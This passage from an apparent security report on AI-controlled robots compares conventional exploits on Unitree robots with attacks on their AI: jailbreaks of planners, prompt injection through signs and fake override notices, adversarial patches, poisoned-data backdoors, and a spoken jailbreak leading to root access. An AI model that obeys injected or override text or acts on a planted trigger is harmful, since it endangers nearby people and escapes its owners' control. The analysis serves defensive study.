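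The Go2 has a related flaw. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-27510 Unitree Go2 Mobile Program Tampering Enables Root RCE*, the robot does not check whether anyone has altered the small programs that owners can build in a phone app, and a tampered program can lead to root access.

A tampered software update and a backdoored model can both reach the owner as an ordinary download. The update can contain any program the attacker likes, but a model is a set of numbers, and if the file holds nothing else, altering it changes only what the robot sees, plans or does with its motors.

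### The attacker's program or the robot's own

Ordinary hacking makes the robot's computer run the attacker's program. An attack on the robot's AI leaves the existing program running but makes it select the action the attacker wants from those the robot can already perform.

The notation for the stages of a robot makes this more exact. The motor commands are c = K(a, x), where a is the action chosen by the learned policy, x is the robot's own state, and K is the motion controller. An attacker can change a by rewording a request, by putting a sign in view or by planting a backdoor. Whichever they do, the result still passes through K, so the motor commands they can obtain are at most

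C_AI = all K(a, x), where a is an action the model can output

Someone with root access can replace K or bypass it:

C_root = all commands c that the motors' electronics accept

A hacker with root access can make a robot do anything that an attacker could make it do through its AI, and more. If a household robot's controller limits the arm to 25 centimetres per second, a jailbroken planner can order the arm to swing at a person, but no faster than the limit. A hacker with root access can remove the limit, unless the maker built it into the hardware. Quarta and colleagues noted in 2017 that makers were moving safety functions from fixed wiring into software, which lets a hacker disable more of them.

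A smaller set of commands can still include very harmful ones. A slow arm can hold a knife, and a robot dog can block a fire exit at walking pace. A robot's maker can also enlarge C_AI by accident, as Unitree did when it let the Go2's planner switch off obstacle avoidance.

Root access also lets an attacker do things unrelated to movement. For *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) ran an automated hacking program on the G1's computer, where it mapped possible attacks on Unitree's servers. He prepared logins to those servers but did not use them. Laflamme lists spying through the camera and microphone, disabling collision detection, and replacing the robot's AI models. A hacker could plant a backdoor by replacing the models, but a backdoor in a model does not by itself give an attacker root access.

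Both kinds of attack can exploit a system that treats input as a command. In UniPwn, the input was a Wi-Fi password, and in CHAI, it was a sign read by a vision-language model. A programmer can fix the first flaw by passing the password to the Wi-Fi software as plain data that the computer never interprets as a command. But nobody has a comparably strict way to make a vision-language model read a sign without being influenced by it.

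### The two kinds of attack compared

| | Ordinary hacking | AI attack |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Network, Bluetooth, maintenance link, software update | Camera, microphone, user's request, training data, supplied model |
| Privilege gained | From movement commands to root | The functions and movements available to the model |
| Reliability | Usually repeatable on the same software version, but rarely measured | From almost never to every time, depending on model, wording and view |
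| Persistence | Can survive a restart and block updates | Usually ends with the conversation or when the object is gone; a backdoor remains |
| Spread | From robot to robot by radio or network | Through copies of a tampered model, or a shared memory |
| Traces left | Altered files and network records, which root access may allow the attacker to erase | An object in view or words in a log, among normal-looking commands |
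| Skill needed | High to find a flaw, low to reuse a published one | From rewording a sentence to lengthy computation |
| Effect of a software update | Removes the flaw if the robot installs a correct fix | Often reduces the weakness without removing it |

The reliability of the two kinds of attack is hard to compare because researchers who attack models usually report success rates over repeated trials, whereas those who hack robots usually show only that an attack works. A software flaw gives the same result each time under the same conditions, but the conditions can vary. The program that Laflamme attacked starts at an unpredictable place in memory, so he first had to use another flaw to find it. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* therefore rates the attack's complexity as high.

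The two kinds of attack differ more clearly in how long they persist. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could add a program to the robot's startup routine and disable the installation of new firmware without the owner knowing. The patch that froze the robot arm of Han and colleagues worked only while it was in view. Backdoors come closest to the persistence of a hacker's program, but replacing the model removes a backdoor and would leave the hacker's program in place.

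AI attacks have so far shown little ability to spread from robot to robot. The closest example is the shared memory in the kitchen simulation by Nagaraja and colleagues. AI attacks can still affect many robots at once, because every robot with the same model has the same weakness. One poster in a busy corridor might mislead each robot that passes it. The robots don't need to infect one another, and the poster's effect on each robot ends when that robot moves on.

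An investigator would look for different evidence after an ordinary hack than after a jailbreak. AHA! warns that anyone examining a robot after UniPwn must check both places where the Wi-Fi settings could run as commands, or they may miss the route the attacker used. After a jailbreak, the security records might look normal, since an accepted user gave an order and the robot ran its own functions. The evidence would be the wording of the request, if someone had kept it. A vision-language model's own explanation may also include the cause, as in the sorting experiment by Samarakoon and colleagues.

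Non-experts can carry out some attacks of both kinds. Quarta and colleagues learned most of what they needed from free technical documents, and ABB offered a free simulator that shared most of its code with the real controller. A used arm with an outdated controller cost from $13,000. Once someone publishes an attack like UniPwn, others can copy it with far less skill. AI attacks range from rewording a refused request, which needs no technical knowledge, to computing patterns, which can take days.

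### What a software update can repair

A correct update removes an ordinary flaw completely, but owners may wait a long time for one. The discoverers of UniPwn contacted Unitree in May 2025, and according to AHA!, the company said in July that a fix might take years. On 29 September, after the flaws had become public, Unitree announced that it had finished most of the repairs, but AHA! found on 7 October that recent updates had not removed the command injection. Mayoral-Vilches said that owners would have to hack their own robots to secure them properly, and advised them to turn off Bluetooth until a fix arrived.

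Factories have another reason to delay updates. Quarta and colleagues cite a manager at the robot maker FANUC who put the lost profit from unplanned downtime at up to $20,000 a minute. A planned update should cost less, but it can introduce new faults into a working production line.

A flaw in an online service can be fixed quickly. Unitree fixed CVE-2026-76640 by changing its servers about two months after Laflamme's report, and owners did not have to install anything.

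Ma and colleagues argue that attacks through a robot's surroundings can still work after software updates. This is plausible for a written sign, because the next model will also be able to read. It is less convincing for a computed pattern, which may fail after an update that replaces the model because such patterns often work poorly on a different model.

### Is the language model, the machine or the connection at fault?

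Researchers who study language models tend to explain a robot's failures by jailbreaks and injected instructions. Those who study machines controlled by computers look at sensors, motors and timing. In 2026, Ma and colleagues argued that neither explanation is enough, because many failures arise in the connection between the parts. They describe three stages, each of which makes the best choice by its own standard:

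- goal: g* maximises U(g), how well the goal fits the request
- path: τ* minimises J_plan(τ), the cost of a path to g*, such as its length
- motor commands: c* minimises J_ctrl(c), the deviation from τ*

None of the three quantities measures whether the result is safe. Suppose someone asks a robot to fetch a fragile glass quickly. The language model correctly selects the glass, the planner finds a short, fast path, and the controller follows it precisely. The glass slips because the robot accelerates too hard for its grip to hold it. The request included the word "fragile", but the planner passed the controller only a path, so the controller did not slow down.

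The example shows that parts that work correctly can combine into an unsafe robot. It does not show how common such failures are, and Ma and colleagues did not measure this in their review of other people's research. Much of their evidence also concerns accidents rather than attacks. Almost any robot failure involves several parts, so there is a risk of blaming every failure on the connection between them. The idea is useful only for failures in which each part did its own job properly.

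By that standard, the attacks differ. UniPwn exploited flaws in conventional software, which a better language model would not have prevented. A planner that agrees to block a fire exit has failed at its own job of refusing harmful requests. Blindfold, which uses a series of harmless-looking steps, is closer to what Ma and colleagues mean, though a good planner should arguably predict the combined result of those steps.

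Some attacks could be prevented by fixing either the AI model or the ordinary software around it. When the Go2's planner turned off obstacle avoidance and walked the robot forward, the collision would have been prevented if the planner had refused or if its function list had not included that switch. The choice between these repairs depends on which is more dependable, and it is much easier to verify that a function has been removed from a list than that a model will refuse to use it.

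### Can encryption and authentication stop AI attacks?

Ma and colleagues write that attacks through the environment bypass digital defences entirely. Encryption and authentication may still help against other AI attacks. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a message, while authentication establishes who sent it and, combined with an integrity check, that nobody altered it on the way.

Neither helps when a genuine message has misleading content. If someone tapes a note to a washing machine, the robot's real camera takes an accurate picture and sends it unaltered to the real planner, so every check succeeds. The same is true of the patterned umbrella and of an owner who jailbreaks their own robot.

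The general claim is wrong, however, because some AI attacks depend on forged or altered messages. For example, *RIPA*'s attack with false LiDAR readings requires access to the robot's internal messages. If the robot accepted readings only from its own sensor, the forged ones would never reach the language model. The same protection would stop an attacker who sets off State Backdoor by falsifying the arm's joint readings over the network, but not one who physically moves the arm to the trigger position. It would also stop someone from using SABER to edit an instruction on its way from the planner to the policy.

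A robot's link to a language model in the cloud can also be attacked. Mayoral-Vilches found that the G1's chatbot service did not verify the identity of the server it connected to. Even with encryption, an attacker between the two could pose as the server, read the conversation and send back different replies. Properly verifying the server would prevent this. Encryption also failed to prevent UniPwn, an example of ordinary hacking, because anyone could find the key used to encrypt its messages.

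Authentication can also stop a stranger from giving orders, including a jailbreak, but only if ordinary software enforces the result. The speaker labels that Steinberg and Gal tested gave mixed results because the decision was left to the model. Software could have discarded the unknown speaker's words before they reached the model, but the robot would then also ignore a bystander who shouts a genuine warning.

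These protections would not stop most of the published attacks, because few of the studies that Liu and colleagues collected involved middleware, networks or outside services. Real attackers may use those routes more often.

Ordinary security checks can detect some tampered models but not others. A developer can publish a digital signature that no longer matches if anyone changes the model file. A buyer who checks the signature would detect an altered copy of an open model, and a robot that checks it before each start could detect the bits flipped in FlipVLA if the attacker had changed the stored file. The signature cannot reveal that the training data contained poisoned demonstrations, because the developer would have signed the model without knowing about the backdoor.

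## Can a flaw in a robot's AI give an attacker the whole machine?

A flaw in a robot's AI can give an attacker the whole machine if the maker has connected a language model to software that runs programs. A jailbreak normally gives an attacker only the functions the model can call, such as walking or sitting. If those include running system commands, the attacker may be able to make the robot's computer do almost anything. In 2025, the security firm DARKNAVY showed that this could happen on a commercial humanoid robot.

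### One sentence that led to root access

In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at the 39th Chaos Communication Congress in December 2025, Qu, Xu and Xiao described how they attacked robots made by Unitree. One attack targeted the robot's agent, a language model that can use tools without a person approving each step. According to the talk's abstract, one spoken or typed sentence was enough to manipulate the agent and then run code as root. The full attack gave the researchers the camera's live picture and control of the speaker.

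Heise's *39C3*, a German news report on the talk, identifies the robot as a G1 humanoid whose agent used a ChatGPT model to turn speech into actions. The abstract describes the agent as running on the robot. Both descriptions can be true if the robot sends what it hears to a model in a data centre and acts on the reply itself.

An attacker who relies on speech has to be close enough for the robot to hear. Qu and colleagues avoided this limit by using a separate flaw in the online service that manages Unitree's robots. They claim in one part of their abstract that they could take over any G1 connected to the internet, and in another that they could take over any Unitree robot. The narrower claim is safer, because Heise describes the agent attack only on the G1. Neither source gives a success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

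DARKNAVY has given other demonstrations that are easy to mistake for this one. Qiao (2025), in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, describes Qu taking over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. The robot stopped responding to its controller and rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. Xiao explained that the hacker first takes control remotely and then drives the motors directly, bypassing the official remote control. Qiao does not mention the language model.

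At the congress, the team also showed a robot that punched a dummy in response to a codeword. Heise explains that the researchers had altered the robot's control software after spending two weeks decoding its protective layer, so the codeword was not itself the attack. The same work unlocked movements that Unitree had blocked on the cheaper G1 Air. A jailbreak alone could not have unlocked them, because it doesn't change the control software.

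### Which part of the attack was an AI weakness?

The model's role in the attack was to turn a stranger's sentence into a system command. Qu and colleagues call this both a jailbreak and a prompt injection. Both terms imply that the model did something its training or instructions should have prevented.

The rest of the problem was excessive permission. The agent could run system commands as root, and it is hard to think of a task an owner might give a humanoid that would require this. If the agent could only have called movements from a list, the same sentence could have triggered at most a movement that Unitree had already programmed.

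Arguably, the model had no weakness and the fault lies entirely with Unitree, because an agent built to run commands for whoever speaks to it is working as designed when it runs one. That depends on what the agent was instructed to refuse, which the abstract does not describe. But even if its instructions were strict, Unitree was relying on a language model to protect root access, and the published jailbreaks give little reason to trust one with that.

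The attack resembles UniPwn, which also ran an attacker's text as a root command. But the fix for UniPwn, treating the input as plain data, would not work here because an agent's system commands are meant to be executed. The software must instead check whether each command is acceptable.

### How the attack reached a second robot

DARKNAVY researchers had already shown the voice attack at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai. Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) warns that "a single whispered word" could give spies an army of robots. The abstract of the later talk refers to a sentence, not a single word, and the attack depends on what that sentence gets the model to do.

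OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* reports that the compromised robot in the demonstration also used short-range wireless signals to infect a robot that was not connected to any network. Some press reports identify the signals as NFC, the technology used for contactless payments, which works over a few centimetres.

The NFC claim is probably wrong. The talk's abstract names Bluetooth, local Wi-Fi and LoRa (a low-power radio technology), but not NFC. It calls short-range connections "near-field radios", which a reporter or translator could easily have confused with NFC (near-field communication). The abstract describes the research as a whole and not the GEEKCon demonstration, so it doesn't establish whether the attack used Bluetooth or LoRa.

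The answer would help show how much control the attacker gained over the second robot. Heise reports that the LoRa link used by the G1's handheld remote control had no encryption and very weak authentication, and that the team showed a recording of an attacker using it to operate someone else's G1. Imitating a remote control lets the attacker command the robot but not run programs on it. Flaws in Unitree's Bluetooth setup, such as UniPwn, have given attackers root access. If the second robot was infected, meaning that it ran the attacker's program, Bluetooth is the more likely route. If it only carried out remote-control commands, LoRa would also explain the result.

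None of these accounts says that the second robot's language model played a part in the attack. The attacker got into the first robot through the AI weakness, and the attack then spread by radio, which could also work against a robot with no trained models. Disconnecting a robot from the internet would block an attack through Unitree's online service, but it would not stop an attack by radio while the robot's short-range radio was on.

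In principle, an infected robot could also spread the attack through AI alone, by using its speaker to say the malicious sentence aloud near another robot's microphone. The accounts of the demonstration do not describe this.

### When can a manipulated model lead to a system takeover?

An attacker who has manipulated a model can go on to take over the system if three conditions hold:

- The model can run code or call system tools.
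- The surrounding software trusts the model's output and runs it without an independent check.
- The process that runs it has high privileges, such as root.

A simple formula shows how these conditions differ from the model's own resistance. Let c, t and h each be 1 if the corresponding condition holds and 0 if it does not, and let m be the chance that one attempt manipulates the model. If the attacker makes n independent attempts, then

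P(takeover) = c · t · h · [1 − (1 − m)ⁿ]

Suppose all three conditions hold and better training reduces m from 90% to 10%. An attacker who tries ten times still succeeds at least once about 65% of the time. If any condition does not hold, the chance is zero however often the attacker tries.

In real systems, attempts are not fully independent, since a model that refuses one wording will often refuse a similar one. A check may also catch only some harmful commands. A program without root rights can still do damage. It may be able to read the agent's conversations, send movement commands through the robot's middleware, or use another software flaw to gain root access.

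Most of the AI components that researchers have attacked do not meet the first condition, because their output cannot be a program.

| AI component | What it outputs | Can a manipulated output run the attacker's code? |
|---|---|---|
| Object tracker | A box around a person | No |
| VLA model such as OpenVLA | Seven numbers for each movement | No |
| Planner with a fixed function list | Calls to those functions | Only if one of the functions runs code |
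| Planner that writes code | Program code | Yes, unless the software restricts what the code can do |
| Agent with system tools | System commands | Yes |

The robot's software will interpret OpenVLA's output as a movement, however well an attacker designs the adversarial patch. The program that loads the image could contain a flaw that lets a malformed file take over the computer, but that flaw would be in ordinary software, not in the AI.

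Planners that write code are a less obvious risk. The maker may intend the model to write only short sequences of movements, but if the software runs whatever code it receives, the model can also open files or start programs, even if nobody has added a tool for system commands.

A written sign could also lead to root access if an agent meets all three conditions and reads text in its camera images. DARKNAVY's demonstration used speech or typed text, and the sign attacks tested so far changed only what a model described or decided, or where a simulated robot went.

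Robots made for developers may be especially likely to give an agent too much access. Lin Yipei, a robotics engineer, told Qiao that Unitree often shipped its four-legged robots with remote login and low-level control enabled to make debugging easier. About 80% of these robots went to research, education and consumer use. Makers of mature products such as cars usually turn these functions off. An agent might also run as root to make the robot's software easier for researchers to change, though Lin did not discuss the agent.

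### A file-path flaw in the G1's chatbot

An attacker can also break into a robot through an AI feature without deceiving a model. Olivier Laflamme, who also found the Bluetooth flaw CVE-2026-76640, disclosed such a flaw in the G1's chatbot service (CVE-2026-76639) on 27 August 2026.

The service accepts uploads of "knowledge" for the chatbot. Paganini explains that it barely checked the names of the uploaded files. A file name can include a path to another folder, so an attacker could make the service save a file outside the upload folder, which is called path traversal. Another program on the robot trusted the files in one of the folders the attacker could reach, and could run them as root.

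VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 Unauthenticated RCE via DDS Bridge and Path Traversal* lists two further weaknesses that made the attack possible. The robot accepted internal control messages from the network without authentication, and it stored an encryption key where any program could read it. The advisory rates the flaw 8.7 out of 10 for severity. The attacker must be on the robot's local network or connected to it directly, but doesn't need a login or any action by the owner.

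| | DARKNAVY's attack on the agent | CVE-2026-76639 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker sends | A sentence | A file with a misleading name |
| What goes wrong | The model produces a harmful system command | The service saves the file in the wrong folder |
| Would a model that could not be manipulated stop it? | Yes | No |
| Would checking file names stop it? | No | Yes |
| Would running with fewer privileges limit it? | Yes | Yes |

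Laflamme's attack does not depend on the model, because the model never has to read the file. A photo-upload service could have the same flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) accordingly classifies the flaw as path traversal, which programmers knew about long before robots had language models.

The same upload feature might also allow an attack on the AI itself through indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker uploads a document with false instructions and the chatbot later follows them. Checking the file name would not prevent this. Laflamme's attack did not use prompt injection.

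Laflamme also used this flaw as a step in his Bluetooth attack. Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), a Russian report, says that Laflamme reproduced the vulnerabilities on four robots. It lists G1 EDU firmware versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2 as affected, while VulnCheck lists every version up to 1.5.2. The Hacker News notes that nobody has confirmed whether other Unitree robots have the same flaws.

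An AI feature adds ordinary code for receiving files, handling messages and connecting to online services, and any of that code can contain ordinary mistakes. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports ten vulnerabilities across different layers of the Unitree Go2, and argues that jailbreaks have drawn attention while the rest of the system remains largely unexplored. CVE-2026-76639 supports that argument. But DARKNAVY's attack shows that jailbreaks can't be studied entirely separately from the rest of the system, because a jailbreak can be the first step in an ordinary break-in.

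### What has Unitree fixed?

According to Heise, Unitree said it could fix the flaw in the G1's LoRa radio link only in its next generation of hardware, so robots already sold will remain vulnerable. The researchers estimated that Unitree had sold more than 50,000 G1s.

Heise does not report a fix for the agent, so it is unclear whether a sentence can still lead to root access on a G1 with current software. The ownership check that stopped Laflamme's Bluetooth attack on other people's robots may not have blocked DARKNAVY's attack. Both attacks exploited Unitree's online services, but the published descriptions do not show that they used the same flaw.

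The situation with CVE-2026-76639 is somewhat better. On 2 September, Xakep reported that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the flaws Laflamme found, but that it was unclear whether owners could get them. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., December 2026) reports that Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. Its source is Laflamme, who had not tested the update himself.

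The update reportedly blocks "the chain", which in that article means the Bluetooth attack that combined both of Laflamme's flaws. Fixing either flaw would block that attack, and CVE-2026-76639 also works alone. The article therefore doesn't show that Unitree has fixed the file-path flaw.

Unitree seems to have become more responsive. It set up a security department in the second half of 2025, after the discoverers of UniPwn first contacted it. Paganini reports that Unitree paid Laflamme $1,000 for the chatbot flaw and $4,000 for the Bluetooth one, and that Laflamme described working with the company as close to ideal.

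It is often unclear whether a flaw in a robot has been fixed. Modern Robotics & A.I. also describes a database of publicly disclosed flaws compiled by the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference. About half of the database's robot-specific records (127 of 255) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of the records for AI software. Some of the other flaws may have been fixed without an announcement, but an owner would have no easy way to tell.

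## Would the demonstrated attacks work on robots in use?

Some of the attacks have already worked on robots in use. Researchers have drawn commercial drones closer with an umbrella, talked a commercial robot dog into harmful acts, and gained root access to a humanoid by speaking or typing to it. The evidence for printed patches and planted backdoors comes from simulators and research robots, so it is much less clear whether those attacks would work on a robot in a warehouse or a home.

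### What researchers tested the attacks on

Researchers' access to the systems they attack can vary a great deal, even within one study. According to *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, from Penn's ASSET Center, the RoboPAIR researchers had full access to the code of the driving model Dolphins, partial access to the Jackal's and none to the Go2's. The table compares the main demonstrations.

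| Demonstration | Where tested | Robot | Access assumed | Degree of control reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned umbrella (FlyTrap) | Real flights | Three commercial drones | An object in view, no access to the drones' software | Redirection |
| Lane stickers | Real car | Tesla Model S with 2018 software | Stickers on the road, no break-in | Redirection |
| Published road-sign attacks | Real cars | Four production models | Public detectors, not the cars' own | Usually no effect |
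| RoboPAIR | Real robots | Unitree Go2, a product, and the Jackal, a research robot | Black-box for the Go2, gray-box for the Jackal | Separate harmful acts, close to command |
| BadRobot and Blindfold | Planner tests, then real arms | Research set-ups | Permission to instruct the robot | Separate harmful acts |
| CHAI signs | Photographs and a simulated drone | Research set-ups | The robot's prompt and test queries to its model | Redirection, only in simulation |
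| False kitchen notices (Nagaraja and colleagues) | Simulation | Research planner | Text in the robot's input | Redirection |
| Printed patches on OpenVLA | Simulation and real arms | Research set-ups | Mostly white-box | Mainly disruption |
| TRAP tablecloth | Includes a physical test | Research set-up | White-box | Redirection |
| MuTRAP backdoor | Planner tests, then a real arm | Research robot | Control of an add-on or its training data | Redirection |
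| GoBA backdoor | Simulation | Research models | Poisoned demonstrations | Redirection |
| INFUSE backdoor | Simulation and a real arm | Research set-up | Control of a base model before release | Disruption |
| Attack on the G1's agent (Qu and colleagues) | Real robot | Unitree G1, a product | Speech or typed text | System takeover |

The attacks that worked on finished products used speech, typed text, or an object that exploited a simple rule for following or steering. None of the attacks on VLA models involved a finished product. One reason may be that researchers can download OpenVLA and run it on a laboratory arm, while the model inside a commercial robot is often secret.

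Unitree made both of the robots over which attackers gained the most control. Other makers' robots aren't necessarily safer, because researchers may have had easier access to Unitree's.

Robey writes that the Go2 is used in war zones and by law enforcement, but a police officer may steer a robot dog with a handheld remote, in which case there is no planner to jailbreak. The number of robots sold is therefore a poor guide to the number at risk from a particular AI attack.

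### The pattern across 96 papers

The review by Gong and colleagues, last updated in June 2026, covers 96 papers and lists 23 attacks on the models themselves, with the access each one assumes. Of the 10 attacks on learned policies, 8 require white-box access (access to the model's internals), compared with 3 of the 13 attacks on planners. An ordinary customer is therefore much better placed to attack a planner than a learned policy.

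Some of these labels are debatable. The review classifies GoBA as white-box, although its attacker only needs to contribute demonstrations. It classifies POEX as black-box, although its attacker computes the added words using a model they know fully. Changing both labels would narrow the gap to 7 of 10 against 4 of 13, which is still substantial.

The review also finds that defences against jailbreaks, prompt injection and adversarial instructions often come from work on chatbots. Researchers usually judge them by whether the model refuses or gives a safe-looking answer, and seldom check the plan, the resulting movements or what a physical robot does. So neither a robot's maker nor an outsider can tell from the published scores whether one of these defences would prevent the harmful act.

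Researchers have tested most of the attacks and defences only in simulation, on standard datasets or on a few kinds of robot. Gong and colleagues name several exceptions, including the printed patches for OpenVLA and the TRAP tablecloth, but say it is unclear whether even these results would hold with a different robot body, sensors or controller. They chose the 96 papers to represent the field rather than cover all of it, so the proportions are only a rough guide to the research as a whole.

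### Why the published success rates may mislead

Gong and colleagues rate 20 of the 23 attacks as highly effective. Their definition of "high" includes substantial damage to the robot's performance as well as consistent success for the attacker, so an attack that only makes an arm drop things can get the same label as one that lets the attacker choose where the arm puts them. They used broad labels because the studies measure success too differently to compare directly.

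For an owner, there is a large difference between a robot that fails and one that an attacker controls. Warehouse staff already deal with robots that stall or drop a parcel, but a robot that delivers the parcel to a thief is a new problem. Research announcements can blur this difference. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes CHAI as hijacking the decisions of autonomous systems, although in most of its tests no robot acted on those decisions.

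Many success rates are also hard to apply to products because the attacks require access to the model's internals. An attacker who can't obtain the robot's model has to prepare the attack on a substitute, and the road-sign attacks that Wang and colleagues prepared this way rarely worked on production cars.

Some studies skip the step in which a robot has to read the attacker's words. Nagaraja and colleagues added their false notices directly to the robot's observations, so they call their success rates an upper bound. They also assumed that the robot had no filter for suspicious input or unsafe actions.

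However, the rates are an upper bound only for the notices tested. CHAI showed that searching for better wording can greatly increase success, so an attacker who did the same might exceed these rates even if the robot's camera is imperfect.

Simulators also remove physical difficulties. In the tests by Nagaraja and colleagues, almost every harmful action that the model attempted succeeded, and the success rate was on average only two percentage points below the attempt rate. But on Grover's real robot arm, most attempts at the harmful task failed.

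A simulator can also make an attack look less damaging than it would be in reality. One of the kitchen tasks was to slice four foods, including an egg. The attacker's notice told the robot to break the egg, but the simulator still allowed the robot to slice it afterward. With one kind of notice, the robot completed 90% of the slicing on average. It could have completed at most 75% if the simulator had not allowed broken eggs to be sliced.

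In the same experiments, the attack's success depended heavily on the task. A message posing as a system override got the robot to complete 50% of the attacker's steps while it was putting food in the fridge and 90% while it was slicing food. The researchers explain that the slicing task took the robot past the egg it had been told to break, so it could find the egg. A success rate from one room and one task may therefore be much too high or too low for another.

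### The models age faster than the robots

Nagaraja and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4V, the model their robot system was designed for. The main CHAI and Blindfold results also come from models that were no longer among the strongest by late 2026.

A result from an older model remains valid for that model but may not apply to the robots people are buying now. An attack from several years ago could still work on a robot someone already owns if the model runs on the robot's own computer and the maker has stopped issuing updates. If the model runs in a data centre, the provider can replace it overnight, and people outside the company may not know whether the attack still works.

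When Sun and colleagues tested the leading models of 2026 as robot controllers, the models still accepted most of the dangerous tasks they were given. These tests are better evidence about current planners than the older jailbreak studies, but they used a research robot rather than a product with its maker's own safeguards.

### What 35 successes in 35 trials can prove

RoboPAIR got the Go2 to carry out a harmful act in all 35 trials. It might still fail sometimes, because an attack that works 95% of the time could succeed 35 times in a row.

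Suppose every trial was independent and had the same chance of success, p. The probability of n successes in n trials is then pⁿ. The standard 95% confidence interval extends down to the value of p at which such a perfect run would have a probability of only 2.5%:

pⁿ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/n)

With n = 35, p is about 0.90, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the true success rate was between 90% and 100%.

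But the researchers tested seven harmful acts five times each. If the dog will block a fire exit once, it will probably do so again when it hears the same request, so the second trial adds less information than a trial of a new act. A common correction estimates how many independent trials the data are worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of repeats of each act, and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 if the repeats are independent to 1 if they all have the same result.

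| Similarity of repeats (ρ) | Equivalent independent trials | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 90% |
| 0.5 | about 12 | 73% |
| 1 | 7 | 59% |

Nobody can estimate ρ from the Go2 results, because every trial succeeded. The Jackal results give a hint. When the researchers asked again with fewer details, three of the 35 trials failed, all involving the same act. If the failures had fallen at random, the chance of this would have been about 1%. The type of act therefore seems to matter, although this was a different robot and a simpler method.

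Even the 59% figure applies only to acts like the seven the researchers chose. It also doesn't account for a possible software update, and repeating the trials would not remove that limitation.

Other studies have far fewer trials. Nagaraja and colleagues ran each attack condition five times and warn against treating the results as precise. Three successes in five independent runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. *RIPA* reports 100 runs for each version of its attack, on five language models from four families. With 60 successes in 100 runs, the range would be about 50% to 70%. More runs of one message in one simulator give a more precise success rate for that setup, but they don't show whether the attack would work on a real street.

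### Reasons the attacks may work more widely

The published results may also understate the danger. Keeping a robot's model secret offers less protection if an attack computed on one model works on another. Some attacks, including FlyTrap's umbrella and RoboPAIR's requests to the Go2, have already transferred to real products in this way.

Progress is less certain for patches that target learned policies. Gong and colleagues classify UPA-RFAS as a highly effective black-box attack, but Han and colleagues found it only slightly more disruptive than a harmless picture. The claim that patches now transfer reliably to policies they weren't designed against needs more independent testing.

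If many robots use the same model, an attacker may not need an attack that transfers between models. Gong and colleagues list 17 representative robot systems. Nine plan with a language model, a vision-language model or a similar general model, and six of those nine were built with OpenAI models. Of the eight VLA systems on the list, five have publicly available components, including OpenVLA and π0. These are mostly research systems, and the list doesn't show how many robots of each kind are in use.

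Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers behind MuTRAP, gives a commercial reason to expect the same pattern outside the laboratory. In Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous*, he says many robotics companies don't train their own language models. They may instead use a model from a third party that knows the field, such as kitchens or warehouses, or can afford the computing power.

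When robots share a model, a single attack is more likely to work on all of them, even if that model is no weaker than the alternatives. Suppose a particular sign has a 5% chance of working on any one model, and there are 1,000 robots. If the robots all use unrelated models, the sign will work on about 50 of them and almost never on more than 75. If they all use the same model, there is a 95% chance that the sign will work on none and a 5% chance that it will work on all 1,000.

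The average is 50 in both cases, but the robots can all fail at once only if they share a model. The attacker can also get a copy of the shared model and keep trying signs until one works, so the first sign's 5% chance of working offers little protection.

Fine-tuning makes the copies of a shared model differ and may stop some attacks from transferring, but it helps less against a backdoor designed to survive it, such as INFUSE.

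### Has anyone used these attacks outside research?

News reports from the second half of 2026 cover demonstrations and disclosed flaws, but those below do not describe a confirmed case of someone maliciously exploiting a robot's AI, though their headlines can suggest otherwise. For example, *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026) describes an August demonstration at Black Hat USA, a security conference, in which a Unitree robot dog attacked a person after people had merely talked to it.

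A round-up of robot security news published by Modern Robotics & A.I. on 4 December 2026 covers flaws that let strangers take over a Unitree humanoid, control other people's Shark robot vacuums, or hijack a military-style robot dog. The flaws are in software and networks, and an attacker can use them without deceiving an AI model.

Incident databases also need careful reading. OECD's *Unitree Robot Bluetooth Flaw Exposes Thousands to Remote Takeover*, an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classifies a software flaw as an incident in which harm has already occurred. Its AI-generated explanation gives the reason as "the vulnerability is confirmed and the risk is active". The entry describes no misuse of a robot. Someone who counted entries without reading them could mistake the discovery of a flaw for an attack.

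These sources cover only a small part of what might have happened. Other collections, such as the AI Incident Database, could contain additional cases, and companies may have handled some attacks privately.

An attack becomes a public report only if the owner notices it, an investigator traces it to the AI, and someone publishes the finding. If N is the number of attacks and d, i and p are the shares that pass each of these stages, the expected number of reports is

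R = N · d · i · p

Suppose, using invented figures, that owners notice half of all attacks, investigators correctly explain a tenth of those, and a fifth of the explained cases become public. A hundred attacks would then produce one public report on average, with about a 37% chance of none. A thousand attacks would produce ten on average, and having none would be extremely unlikely. A lack of reports is therefore better evidence against widespread attacks than against a small number.

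The second stage may be especially weak for robots. Gong and colleagues warn that records of a robot's updates, inputs and actions are often incomplete or unavailable, so it can be hard to establish where a failure began. A robot that follows a false sign may seem to have made a mistake, especially if the attacker has removed the sign. An attack that seriously injured someone would probably be investigated more closely, so the absence of reports is stronger evidence against severe attacks than against minor ones.

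Even if nobody has yet attacked a robot this way, that wouldn't show that the attacks fail. So far, there may be few robots with a suitable planner in places where an attacker would gain much. Criminals may also have easier options, such as UniPwn, the Bluetooth attack that IEEE Spectrum reported.

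## What stops these attacks, and how well?

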